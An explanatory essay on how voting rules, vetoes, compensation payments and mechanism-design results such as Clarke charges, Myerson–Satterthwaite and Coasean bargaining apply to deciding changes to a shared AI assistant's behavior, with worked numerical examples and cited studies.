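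In the European Union, a government can use its veto to get something unrelated to the decision. As of 2026, the 27 governments in the EU Council need unanimity for most foreign policy decisions, taxes, new members and the long-term budget. Most other laws need the support of at least 15 countries with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. In December 2025, EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion. In February 2026, Hungary held up the loan and demanded that Russian oil deliveries resume through a pipeline across Ukraine. This looks like holding out, because the agreed terms already spared Hungary from sharing the loan's cost, although its government also objected to funding Ukraine's war effort.

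Other governments look for ways around the veto. The EU's freeze on the assets of Russia's central bank used to need unanimous renewal every six months. In December 2025, the EU moved the freeze to an emergency economic power that requires only a qualified majority. Abolishing the unanimity rule altogether is harder, because that generally requires unanimous consent too.

In EU foreign policy, a government can also abstain from a decision instead of blocking it, and then doesn't have to apply it. OpenAI similarly lets users opt out of some default behaviors by overriding them.

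### Giving each group part of a veto

A developer could weaken holdouts by accepting near-unanimity, as Wicksell did. If 90 out of 100 people must agree, the group can ignore a few who ask for too much. But it can also override ten people who hate a change, while any eleven can block a change they barely mind.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for rules without this sudden jump. People rank a list of options and say which ones they find acceptable. A rule then removes some options, and the final decision-maker chooses from the rest. The simplest rule is an *approval threshold*, which keeps an option if enough people find it acceptable.

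In the early 1980s, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a *proportional veto*, which lets a group of s people among n block up to a share s/n of the options. Twenty people among 100 can therefore block up to a fifth of the list. In Dong and colleagues' version, the group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and

share of the options that all of them prefer to it > 1 − s/n.

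This means the 20 people can block an option only if all of them prefer more than 80 percent of the list to it. If each of them dislikes a different option, each has only a 1 percent veto to use against it.

Under Dong and colleagues' *approval-weighted* version, an option is easier to block when fewer people accept it. They divide the number of objectors by the number of people who find the option acceptable, instead of by the whole group. If the other 80 people all accept an option, the 20 objectors' share is 20/80, or 25 percent. If only 40 people accept it, their share is 50 percent. An option that fewer than half of the people accept never passes. The share of options that a united group can be sure of blocking in each case is roughly:

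| Objectors among 100 people | 90% approval threshold | Proportional veto, s/n | Approval-weighted veto, s/(n−s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 5% | 5.3% |
| 10 | none | 10% | 11.1% |
| 20 | all | 20% | 25% |
| 40 | all | 40% | 66.7% |

To compare the rules, suppose three equal-sized groups, A, B and C, can choose any whole-number caution setting from 0 to 10. Their ideal settings are 2, 5 and 8 respectively, and each group accepts any setting within four steps of its ideal.

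| Rule | Settings that remain |
|---|---|
| Majority approval | 1 to 9 |
| Proportional veto | 3 to 7 |
| Approval-weighted veto | 4 to 6 |
| 90% approval | 4 to 6 |

Under the proportional veto, C can block settings 0, 1 and 2, but not 3. Because C is a third of the users, it can block a setting only if it prefers more than 67 percent of the settings to that one, and it prefers only 7 of the 11, or 64 percent, to 3. Under the approval-weighted version, the threshold for blocking 3 is only 50 percent, because half as many users object to 3 as accept it, so C can block it.

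Neither kind of veto favors the behavior already in place, because the current setting plays no part in these calculations. A default of 8, which a unanimity rule would keep forever, fails under both. Both also limit what a single holdout can gain. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer honestly, but C could gain by lying. Under the approval-weighted rule, it could rank 1 to 5 last and call everything below 6 unacceptable, which would leave only 6. But if A and B answer honestly, C can block at most five of the six settings that both accept. It can push the result in its direction, but it can't block every setting until the others pay. If A also lies and calls 6 unacceptable, no setting remains.

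The approval-weighted veto can block every option. Moulin showed that s/n is the largest veto a rule can give every group without risking that no option remains. Suppose 100 people form five equal groups and there are 20 options. Each group finds four options unacceptable, and no two groups object to the same one. The approval-weighted rule blocks all 20, although 80 percent of the people accept each of them. The developer would then need a fallback, which brings back the problem of choosing a default. The proportional veto leaves five options, because each group can block only three.

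Both kinds of veto also give power to whoever writes the list of options. If a developer adds ten near-copies of setting 0 to the list of caution settings, settings 1 and 2 no longer fall in C's bottom third, so the proportional veto no longer blocks them. Users would therefore need some control over which options the developer includes.

### What people accepted in OpenAI's data

Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five datasets, including one about AI answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI collected it. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four possible answers to invented questions on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. On average, about 17 people judged the answers to each question. Participants could also mark answers as unacceptable, and Dong and colleagues counted every unmarked answer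 as acceptable.

For 175 of the 319 prompts that Dong and colleagues used (55 percent), at least one of the four answers was acceptable to everyone who judged it. The share would have been higher if they had included prompts on which nobody objected to any answer. OpenAI had generated the answers to represent different points of view, so a developer that tried to write an answer everyone could accept might succeed more often.

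But agreement among 17 people is weak evidence that the whole public would agree. If 4 percent of the public would reject an answer, there is a 50 percent chance that 17 randomly chosen people will all accept it (0.96^17). With 100 people, the chance is less than 2 percent.

On 50 of the 319 prompts, a simple majority threshold failed the minority-protection test by letting through at least one answer that the proportional veto would have blocked. On 52 prompts, the proportional veto let through an answer that fewer than half of the raters accepted. The approval-weighted version avoided both problems on every prompt, as its definition guarantees.

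Small minorities still had little protection, because there were only four answers to choose from. In a group of 17, five people must agree to block even the worst answer under the proportional veto. Under the approval-weighted version, four are enough if the other 13 accept the answer. A group of 1 percent of users could block an option under either rule only if the list had about 100 options or more.

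On 132 of the 175 prompts that had an answer everyone accepted, the approval-weighted rule also let through an answer that somebody rejected. Dong and colleagues propose an extra step that removes such answers whenever everyone accepts another answer. This is a sensible use of unanimity because it requires a unanimous choice only when one exists, so the group can still decide on other prompts.

These results concern single answers, but changing a shared AI system affects many answers at once. If each prompt independently has a 55 percent chance of having an answer that everyone accepts, the chance that ten prompts all have one is about 0.25 percent. The raters also didn't compare new answers with their assistant's current ones. Someone can find a new answer acceptable and still prefer the old one, so even an answer that all 17 people accept could leave some of them worse off.

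## Compensating the losers in theory

A veto stops a change that hurts somebody, even if everyone else would gain far more. The winners can sometimes get the change through by sharing their gains, so that everyone keeps a veto but the losers no longer have a reason to use it. For example, the people who wanted the bridge could pay the ferry worker.

### Paying for a change

Suppose one step on the assistant's caution scale is worth one unit of money to each group. A move from 6 to 5 is then worth 1 each to A and B and costs C 1. If A and B pay 0.75 each, all three gain:

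| Group | Effect of the move | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| B | +1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| C | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Any total between 1 and 2 works. At exactly 1 C only breaks even, and at exactly 2 A and B do.

Without payments, any default between 2 and 8 is permanent. With them, the groups can reach 5 from any of these defaults, because two groups gain from each step toward 5 and only one loses. If the default is 8, A and B gain 3 each from a move to 5 and can pay C for its loss of 3. If the default is 2, B and C gain 3 each and can pay A. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will reach the efficient outcome no matter who starts with the right to decide. Economists call this the Coase theorem.

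The default still determines who pays whom. C receives money if the default is cautious and pays if it is permissive. Compensation also favors richer groups. A poor group may accept a small sum for a serious loss because it needs the cash, and it can offer little to change a default it hates.

### When the winners could pay but don't

In the example, C receives the 1.5, so this is *actual compensation*. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker condition, *potential compensation*. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. The move from 6 to 5 passes because A and B gain 2 and C loses 1, even if C gets nothing.

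Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of its grain tariffs, which made bread cheaper but reduced landlords' income. He thought that economists could show the gains were large enough to compensate the landlords, but that whether to compensate them was a political question.

The obvious objection is that unpaid losers have not consented to the change. C does not benefit if A and B could have paid 1.5 but kept the money. Kaldor and Hicks also wanted to avoid comparing one person's well-being with another's. Actual payment avoids this because C decides whether 1.5 is enough. Approving the change without payment requires assuming that a unit of money matters as much to C as to A and B, which is the kind of comparison the test was meant to avoid.

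Paying compensation also provides evidence of how large the loss is. If C accepts 1.5, its loss was probably no greater than that. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, someone has to estimate the loss instead, and a developer that will never have to pay has little reason to look for it carefully.

Defenders of the test reply that compensating people is expensive. If finding C's members and sending them money costs 1.5, that exceeds the net gain of 1, so requiring compensation means giving up a worthwhile change. They add that over many changes most people will gain more than they lose. This argument resembles Buchanan and Tullock's case for a two-thirds rule, and it fails in the same way for a group that loses every time.

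In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found another problem: a change and its reversal can both pass. Suppose Ana and Ben have monthly allowances of videos and research reports that an assistant makes for them. Both prefer one of each to two of the same kind.

| Plan | Ana has | Ben has |
|---|---|---|
| Old plan | 2 videos | 1 report |
| New plan | 1 video | 2 reports |
| New plan, if Ben gives Ana a report | 1 video, 1 report | 1 report |
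| Old plan, if Ana gives Ben a video | 1 video | 1 video, 1 report |

The new plan helps Ben and hurts Ana. It passes the compensation test because Ben could compensate Ana with a report, which would leave her better off than under the old plan and him no worse off. Once the new plan is in force, returning to the old one also passes, because Ana could compensate Ben with a video, which would leave him better off than under the new plan and her no worse off.

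This can't happen in the caution example, where each step always has the same money value. A and B gain 2 from the move and C loses 1, so C could never compensate them for undoing it. It happens to Ana and Ben because the value of a report or a video depends on what else they have.

Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails it. Neither plan passes this double test against the other, so whichever plan is the default stays in place.

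### Selling prices and buying prices

People can demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) recounts a 1990 experiment on coffee mugs in which the median selling price was $7.12 and the median buying price was $2.87.

Suppose C demands 3 to leave a setting of 6 but would pay only 1 to return to it. A and B would each pay up to 1 to gain a step and demand at least 1 to give one up.

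| Default | Proposed setting | Most the winners will pay | Least the losers will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 stays |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 or more | 5 stays |

Either default stays in place, so compensation has not removed the default's advantage. If all three groups have the same ratio of selling to buying price, and that ratio is below 2, payments can bring the assistant to 5 from any default between 2 and 8. If the ratio is above 2, each of those defaults is permanent again.

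Measured ratios fall on both sides of this line. A 2002 review by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found an average of about 7. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found 3.28 overall and 6.23 for environmental goods. In health care, *A systematic review of the willingness-to-accept and willingness-to-pay disparities* (Wang, Yan and Li, 2025) found a median of 1.61 across 35 studies and subgroups, with a range from 0.14 to 29.19. The selling price was higher than the buying price in 29 of the 35.

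The kind of good partly explains the spread. Tunçel and Hammitt found that the gap is larger for public goods and other goods that people don't normally buy than for ordinary private goods, and smaller when people have experience valuing the good in a market or in repeated trials. Wang and colleagues found a median of 3.55 where the health outcome was uncertain, compared with 1.53 for care by family and friends. A change to a shared assistant resembles the goods with large gaps, since people have no practice in accepting money for a less cautious assistant and can't be sure how an update will affect them.

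Economists disagree about why the gap exists, but many attribute it to *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 4,000 US adults, who bought and sold lottery tickets for real rewards. On average, people demanded 90 percent of a ticket's expected value to sell it and would pay 68 percent to buy it. But people who were more averse to losses in gambles did not have a larger gap.

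Caution is one explanation that fits these results better. Someone who isn't sure whether a change would cost them 0.5 or 3 may refuse to accept it for less than 3 and refuse to pay more than 0.5 to prevent it. If caution is the main cause, letting people try an update first should narrow the gap between the two amounts.

Wealth limits how much people can pay, but not how much compensation they can demand. People also demand more for giving up something they can't replace, and many #keep4o supporters saw GPT-4o as irreplaceable.

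The average gap between selling and buying prices hides large differences between people. In Chapman and colleagues' surveys, 58 percent of participants had a higher selling price, 12 percent had equal prices and 30 percent had a higher buying price, though the coarse price lists may explain some of the last group. What someone would pay barely predicted what they would demand, so a developer can't estimate the compensation each user would demand for losing a feature by asking what they would pay to keep it and multiplying by three.

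The gap also affects the Kaldor–Hicks test. The move from 6 to 5 passes if an auditor uses C's buying price, the 1 that C would pay to keep the setting at 6. It fails if the auditor uses C's selling price, the 3 that C would demand to give that setting up. Wang and colleagues warn that health officials who look only at buying prices may undervalue losses and disadvantage existing patients. Selling prices fit the Pareto requirement better because they measure what would make a loser accept the change.

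### Getting people to tell the truth

The examples so far assume that everyone knows what a change is worth to each group. In practice, only C may know how much it would lose. If A and B gain 1 each and C loses 1, C can claim a loss of 1.9 and still get a deal. A and B have an incentive to understate their gains so that they pay less. If each claims a gain of only 0.4, their total of 0.8 doesn't cover C's true loss, and a worthwhile change fails.

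Between 1961 and 1973, the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out payments that remove the incentives to misreport gains and losses. In one version, each group reports its gain or loss, and the change goes ahead if the reports add up to more than zero. If it does, each group receives the sum of the other groups' reports, or pays that amount if the sum is negative.

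C's report now affects whether the change goes ahead but not how much C receives. If A and B each report a gain of 1, C receives 2 when the change goes ahead. If C's true loss is 1, the change leaves it 1 better off, and an honest report lets it happen. Claiming a loss of 1.9 would bring C nothing extra, and claiming 3 would block the change. If C's true loss is 2.5, the payment would not cover it, and an honest report would block the change. C therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and the same is true of A and B.

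Everyone has a reason to consent, because each group ends up with the total gain of 1. The trouble is that three groups receive 1 each when the change has produced only 1 altogether, so someone outside has to supply the other 2. In general, if the total gain is S and there are n people, the shortfall is

(n − 1) × S.

With a million users, it is 999,999 times the whole benefit of the change.

Clarke's version recovers the money by charging each group what the others would have gained if the decision had been made without it. This charge doesn't depend on the group's own report, so reporting honestly is still its best strategy.

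| Group | Effect of the move | Sum of the others' reports | Clarke's charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| C | −1 | +2 | 2 | −1 |

Without C, A and B would have made the change and gained 2, so C is charged 2, which cancels the payment it receives. The developer no longer needs outside money, but C is worse off by 1 and would veto the change.

Clarke's charge can also produce a surplus. If C's true loss is 1.5, the change still goes ahead, but it would fail if either A or B were left out, so each of them pays 0.5, for a total of 1. If the developer gave that money to C, C could increase it by claiming a loss of 1.9, because A and B would then pay 0.9 each. To keep C honest, the developer has to give the money to somebody outside the three groups. The surplus becomes small in a very large group, where one person rarely changes the result,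 but the losers still receive nothing.

### Why no payment scheme solves the problem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that a cleverer scheme can't avoid these difficulties, even with only two people. They studied a buyer and a seller, but the same mathematics applies to one person who gains from a change and another who loses. Each knows only his or her own value, the two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. No scheme can then meet all of these conditions:

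- The change happens whenever the gain exceeds the loss, and only then.
- Both people take part voluntarily.
- Nobody outside adds money.
- Neither person can do better by misreporting.

The payments in the previous section show why. A scheme that always makes the right decision and gives nobody a reason to lie has to leave each person with the whole gain on average, minus a fixed charge. Because people can refuse to take part, the charge must be low enough that even those who expect to gain almost nothing will join. If both people's values can be anything from 0 to 1, the charge has to be zero. The scheme then has to give each of the two people the whole gain on average, which adds up to twice the gain available.

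The damage can be modest when only two people bargain. Suppose the winner's gain and the loser's loss are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the change is worthwhile half the time. The winner offers a price and the loser asks for one. If the offer at least matches the asking price, they make the change at the price halfway between the two. They may end up agreeing only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least a quarter, which happens 28 percent of the time. But the deals they miss are the least valuable ones, so they still get 84 percent of the possible benefit, the most that any voluntary scheme without outside money can achieve here.

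The theorem also assumes that the value people place on money doesn't depend on their wealth or the risk they face. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient agreements become possible if people dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay.

A different default can help too. Myerson and Satterthwaite's seller starts with the whole good, much as C has exactly what it wants when the default is 8. In 1987 Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed that two people who start with equal shares can reach an efficient agreement. For an assistant, equal shares could mean tossing a coin between two settings if talks fail.

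Suppose two groups bid for their preferred settings, and the higher bidder gets its setting and pays half of its bid to the other group. If the value each group places on its setting is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, each group does best by bidding two-thirds of that value. The group that cares more then always wins, no outside money is needed, and both groups expect to do better than with the coin toss.

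The problem becomes much worse with many people. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that everyone must accept. If people's values are private and independent, then under mild further conditions, the chance that a worthwhile change goes ahead approaches zero as the group grows. In one of the paper's examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the change is worthwhile.

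Suppose an update would earn a developer 0.6 per user. Each user has an independent 50 percent chance of losing 1 and otherwise loses nothing, and only the user knows whether they will lose. With many users, the average loss will be close to 0.5, so the developer's gain will almost certainly exceed the users' total loss.

Since everyone has a veto, the developer must pay 1 to each user who loses 1. But users who lose nothing can claim the same loss. Among 100 users, one more claim hardly affects the decision, so a user can get money by lying with little risk of stopping the change. To keep people honest, the developer has to pay almost everyone about 1, but it has only 0.6 per user.

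It could discourage false claims by making the release less likely each time somebody claims a loss. For the money to be enough, a claim by any one user would have to reduce the chance of release a great deal:

P(release | this user claims a loss) ≤ 0.6 × P(release).

By Bayes' rule, the losers' average share across the updates the developer releases can then be at most 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. In a large group, the share is nearly always close to 50 percent, so the developer can hardly ever release an update.

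| Users | Chance that the update is worthwhile | Highest possible chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 83% | 24% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.007% |

A near-unanimity rule avoids the problem only by leaving some losers unpaid. Suppose 5 percent of users each lose 1 unit. Under unanimity, the developer would have to pay almost everyone about 1 unit, which is 20 times the average loss across all users. If the change needed only nine-tenths of the vote, it could pass with 95 percent and the developer could pay nobody.

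Mailath and Postlewaite's result also depends on the change applying to everyone. If the developer can sell a new feature only to those who want it, nobody else has to be paid, but that part of the system is no longer shared.

The assumption that people's losses are independent is doubtful for an AI update, which may turn out to be bad for most people or for hardly anyone. In *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, Pesendorfer (1998) studied a polluting plant whose neighbors' losses depend partly on a shared unknown, such as how dangerous the smoke is. He found that a payment scheme can lead to the right decision when many people are affected, provided somebody can use a surplus from one case to cover a shortfall in another.

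The scheme pays people who claim a loss only if everyone claims one. Suppose the share of users that the same update tends to hurt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Among 100 users, someone who would be hurt sees about a 1 in 50 chance that all the others would be too, while someone who would not be hurt sees about a 1 in 5,000 chance. If each user receives about 18 when everyone claims a loss, the payment is worth 0.36 on average to a user who would be hurt, which is just enough to cover the expected loss. It is worth less than 0.004 to a user who would not be hurt, who therefore has little to gain by lying.

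But if everyone would lose 1, an update that earns 0.6 per user isn't worthwhile, and the developer doesn't release it. The scheme therefore pays the losers only when the change doesn't happen. They may all have accepted this beforehand, when the payment was worth as much to them as the expected loss, but some of them end up worse off. People who dislike risk might not have accepted it at all.

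## Compensating the losers in practice

The payment schemes described so far assume that a large enough sum makes up for any loss. But in several studies, offering people money made them less willing to agree.

### When money makes people refuse

In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site there. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that 50.8 percent said yes without payment, but only 24.6 percent of the same people did when asked to suppose that parliament would pay every resident several thousand dollars a year. The size of the payment made no difference. When the interviewers raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person accepted. In a second survey of 206 people, support fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent when payment was offered.

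Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many residents had been willing to accept the site out of civic duty, and that the offer of money weakened this motive. The survey can't show how people would have reacted to real money, and people who hear the same question twice may look for a reason to change their answer. Still, the result suggests that a developer can lose consent it already had by offering to pay for it.

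Research on incentives for blood donation is mixed. In a Swedish experiment published in 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson found that offering women about $7 to become donors cut the share who agreed from 52 to 30 percent. Letting them give the money to charity brought the share back to 53 percent. Men showed no clear drop. But in 2013, Nicola Lacetera and colleagues reviewed incentives used in real donation drives and found that nearly all increased donations.

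In 2007, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues published experiments on issues that people hold sacred, meaning that they refuse to trade them for money or comfort. In the experiments, 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students each read one version of a peace deal. In the basic version, the reader's side gave up something many of its members held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. A second version added a material benefit, and in a third the other side also gave up something it held sacred. Among people who held the issue sacred, the material benefit increased support for violent opposition to the deal, while the other side's sacrifice reduced that support.

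In 2010, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues reported a similar backlash among a small share of Iranians when a deal offered economic rewards for giving up nuclear energy. They found no such effect for nuclear weapons, so the seriousness of the subject doesn't by itself explain the reaction. *Cultural evolution in adaptive management of grassroots activism in BC, Canada* summarizes the anthropologist Scott Atran's account, in which people harden this way when a position has become a mark of belonging to a group, they identify strongly with that group, and they feel it is under threat. *What Sustains Wars* concludes that trying to buy off the most committed fighters could well backfire.

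Agreement may still be possible in such conflicts. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* compared 256 possible deals using representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals improved daily life, for example through freedom of movement and access to holy sites for everyone. These results are for whole groups, so the most committed members of either might still reject these deals.

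An AI developer could therefore compensate some losses with money but not others. Someone whose assistant no longer converts invoices correctly has lost time, which a refund might cover. Someone who thinks it is wrong for an assistant to write sexual stories about real people won't change their mind for $10, and may find the offer insulting. They might more readily accept a change elsewhere in the assistant's behavior, especially if the other side has to give something up. Supporters of #keep4o also seldom asked for money.

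### How company law replaced a veto with a price

American company law once required every shareholder's consent to a merger or other fundamental change. According to *Squeeze-Out Mergers*, small minorities used this veto to extract unfair concessions from the majority. Most states responded by letting a majority decide. *The Case for Iterative Statutory Reform* (Thompson 2011) explains that state laws added a new protection, the *appraisal right*, at the same time. It lets a shareholder who opposes a merger demand the fair value of their shares in cash from the company.

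To use this right, a shareholder usually has to withhold their vote from the merger, file a demand in time and wait for a court to decide what the shares were worth. An objecting shareholder can't stop the merger or set the price, so holding out is far less profitable than it was under unanimity. The right can also help shareholders who never use it. A New Zealand Law Commission report notes that the threat of a court case and an uncertain award should encourage majority owners to offer fair terms.

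That threat matters because, as *Fundamental Corporate Changes, Minority Shareholders, and Business Purposes* (2018) points out, a majority that can force through a merger can also use it to squeeze out the minority and enrich itself.

Valuing the shares can be hard even when they have a market price. In 2013, the founder of the computer company Dell and an investment firm bought it for $13.75 a share. A Delaware judge later put the fair value at $17.62, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision because he had given the deal price no weight. The fund manager T. Rowe Price opposed the deal but lost its appraisal right because it had voted for the deal by mistake.

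Appraisal does not guarantee a Pareto improvement. Suppose the court values a share at 10, but the founder's granddaughter would not sell hers for less than 14. She receives 10 and is 4 worse off by her own valuation. This is tolerable in company law because most people hold shares as an investment, and shares are interchangeable.

No market price measures what a user loses when an AI system's behavior changes. Someone who pays $20 a month for an assistant might value it at $21 or $2,000, and someone on the free plan pays nothing. A developer could agree to let an independent arbitrator settle claims, but the arbitrator would have no accepted way to value a familiar personality. The developer also cannot identify everyone affected. It knows its subscribers, but not everyone who uses the assistant without signing in, or the people others use it to harm.

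A developer could more easily copy the merger contracts that let a buyer abandon the deal if too many shareholders demand appraisal, a right buyers sometimes reserve. It could promise to compensate every objector but withdraw the update if more than a tenth objected. This would amount to a nine-tenths rule with payment for the outvoted minority.

### What a developer could offer

Developers have other ways to compensate users besides money, and each raises different questions about cost and fraud.

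| Offer | Who pays | Who qualifies | How to catch false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued access to the old model | The developer, or subscribers through higher prices | People who used the old model regularly before the announcement | Check usage records |
| Longer notice before the old model closes | The developer, which runs two models for longer | Everyone who uses the old model | No claims to check |
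| Refunds or credits | The developer | People who can show a loss, such as a regular task that now fails | Run the task on both models |
| An offsetting change in behavior | Users who dislike the second change | The group that lost from the first | Test both changes on a random sample of the group |

Continued access to the old model has an advantage over money because people who prefer the new model have little reason to ask for the old one. Suppose an update makes 1 percent of a million users worse off by 10 each. Refunds of 10 would cost the developer 100,000 if only those 10,000 people claimed them, but 1 million if 10 percent of all users did. If keeping the old model running costs 50,000 plus 2 per user, and only the losers use it, the total is 70,000.

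The fixed cost of keeping an old model doesn't shrink as people leave. When only 1,000 users remain, the developer pays 52 per person to prevent a loss of 10. It could charge them a fee, but then they would be paying to keep what they already had. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025, the remedy had a similar drawback because it helped only paying users. Keeping an old model is also a poor remedy when the developer is retiring it because it is dangerous.

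Advance notice helps people whose loss is mostly the effort of adjusting. A business can test the new model on its own documents and rewrite its instructions before the old one is retired. Someone attached to the old model's personality gets a few more months with it but then suffers much the same loss.

Refunds are the hardest to police because nearly every update introduces some new mistakes, so many users could find a task that the new model fails. The developer could limit claims to tasks that a user often performed before the announcement, but checking this would mean looking through private conversations. Requiring a failed task would also exclude people who lost a companion.

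With an offsetting change, nobody files an individual claim, but a group can exaggerate how much it wants something in return. In the earlier package, group C accepted less caution in exchange for sources on medical answers. Exaggerating its interest in the sources would have been risky, because C could have ended up with a bad deal. Exaggerating its loss from the lower caution would be safer and could win C a larger concession. Testing a random sample of C's members would help only if the test measured more than their stated preferences.

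### Paying to influence a shared model

Instead of compensating people after a change, a provider could charge them for their influence on it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialties. Each group reports its size and its preferences, and the provider trains the model to maximize

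w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n − D,

where w_i is the size of group i, v_i is the value of the model to each member and D is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Without payments, groups usually gain by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the starting model gives direct and cautious answers equally often. A values direct answers at 1 and cautious ones at 0.5, and B has the opposite values. The model stays as it is if both report honestly, but it moves toward direct answers if A claims that cautious ones are worth nothing to it.

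Sun and colleagues stop this with a version of Clarke's charge that also counts the penalty D. With a moderate penalty (a quarter of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions), the results are:

| A's report | Direct answers | Value to A | A's charge | A's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Exaggerated | 88% | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

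A now does better by being honest. But B also pays 0.11, so both groups pay for a model that hasn't changed, and both would have been better off leaving it alone. The scheme guarantees only that an honest group's value minus its charge won't fall below zero, not that the group will do at least as well as it did with the old model. Its charges are never negative, so a group that loses from the training receives no compensation. Under a unanimity rule, both A and B would refuse to take part.

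Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small open model, with one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted humor. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or by playing down what the other group wanted. Once they added the charges, honest reporting gave the best result in every case they tried. Calculating the charges exactly requires one extra round of training for each group. The provider can save money by using model versions saved during the main training, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or by stopping the extra rounds early, which can produce negative charges.

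Newer work relaxes some of these demands. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts the payments to people who only compare options, without putting a number on each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training methods that discourage false preference reports, and notes a tradeoff with the quality of the resulting model.

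*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes auctions for influence over individual answers, in which each advertiser supplies a language model and a bid. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. In one version of the auction, the probability of each token is the average of the advertisers' probabilities, weighted by their bids. If one advertiser bids 3 and its model gives a token an 80 percent chance, while another bids 1 and its model gives it 20 percent, the token's chance is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65 percent. An advertiser's charge is based on the lowest bid that would have produced the token it preferred. In a demonstration with a fictional airline and a fictional resort, intermediate bids produced a joint advertisement for both.

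Three papers from 2026 develop the idea further. *Token-Level Advertising* describes a method that gradually settles on one winning advertiser as the model writes. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* describes selling influence over the parts of a model's internal activity that make it more likely to recommend a particular brand. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* describes a method meant to balance advertising income against keeping answers close to what the model would otherwise have written.

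These auctions do little for a minority of users. The users who read the answers don't bid, and they receive no payment if the answers get worse. If groups of users did bid, a poor group with strong objections could have less influence than it would under a majority vote.

### AI agents as bargainers

Bargaining among millions of people has always been too expensive. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could change this. He imagines that everyone has an agent that makes small deals for them based on their wishes. A delivery truck's agent, for instance, would pay a fee to drive down a street where a child has asthma, or choose another route. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, says AI is already sharply reducing the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements.

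*The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives reasons to expect AI agents to make bargaining much easier. An agent can compare thousands of options, hold many negotiations at once and turn an ordinary description of someone's tastes into a detailed ranking. A user's agent could read a shared assistant's long behavior specification, find the few changes that affect the user and ask for something in return for accepting them. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, easier bargaining would justify a higher voting threshold.

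Krier's essay helped inspire a trial in a temporary village in California in June 2026. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that 239 agents held 11,593 negotiations, mostly about whether two residents should meet. For accepted introductions, the median negotiation took 4.9 seconds, and the median time from discovering a match to both people agreeing was 20 hours.

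At that speed, a million agents could each talk to every other agent, one at a time, in about 57 days. If they all dealt with one central negotiator, each would need only one conversation. But introductions are much easier than changes to a shared system, because two people can meet without anyone else's consent.

Krier recognizes the holdout problem and suggests that a group pool its demands. For example, when a developer wants to build something ugly, each neighbor privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that because everyone receives the same payment, overstating a demand only risks losing the deal.

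This works less well when everyone must agree, because the common price has to satisfy the neighbor who demands the most. Suppose nine neighbors would accept 1 and the tenth needs 5. The developer would have to pay all ten of them 5, or 50 in total, to cover losses of only 14. If the building is worth 40 to the developer, a worthwhile deal fails. If it is worth 70, the tenth neighbor can raise everyone's payment by asking for 7. Paying each person only what they ask for would give all of them a reason to ask for more. Faster software doesn't remove this conflict, which the impossibility theorems describe.

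Krier's other remedy is a yearly fee based on the loss a person claims. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that the developer makes the change and pays the claim. Each extra unit claimed then brings in 0.2 on average, so exaggerating is still profitable if the fee is 5 percent of the claim. A 20 percent fee removes the profit, but someone with a true loss of 10 then has to pay 2 a year to protect what they already have.

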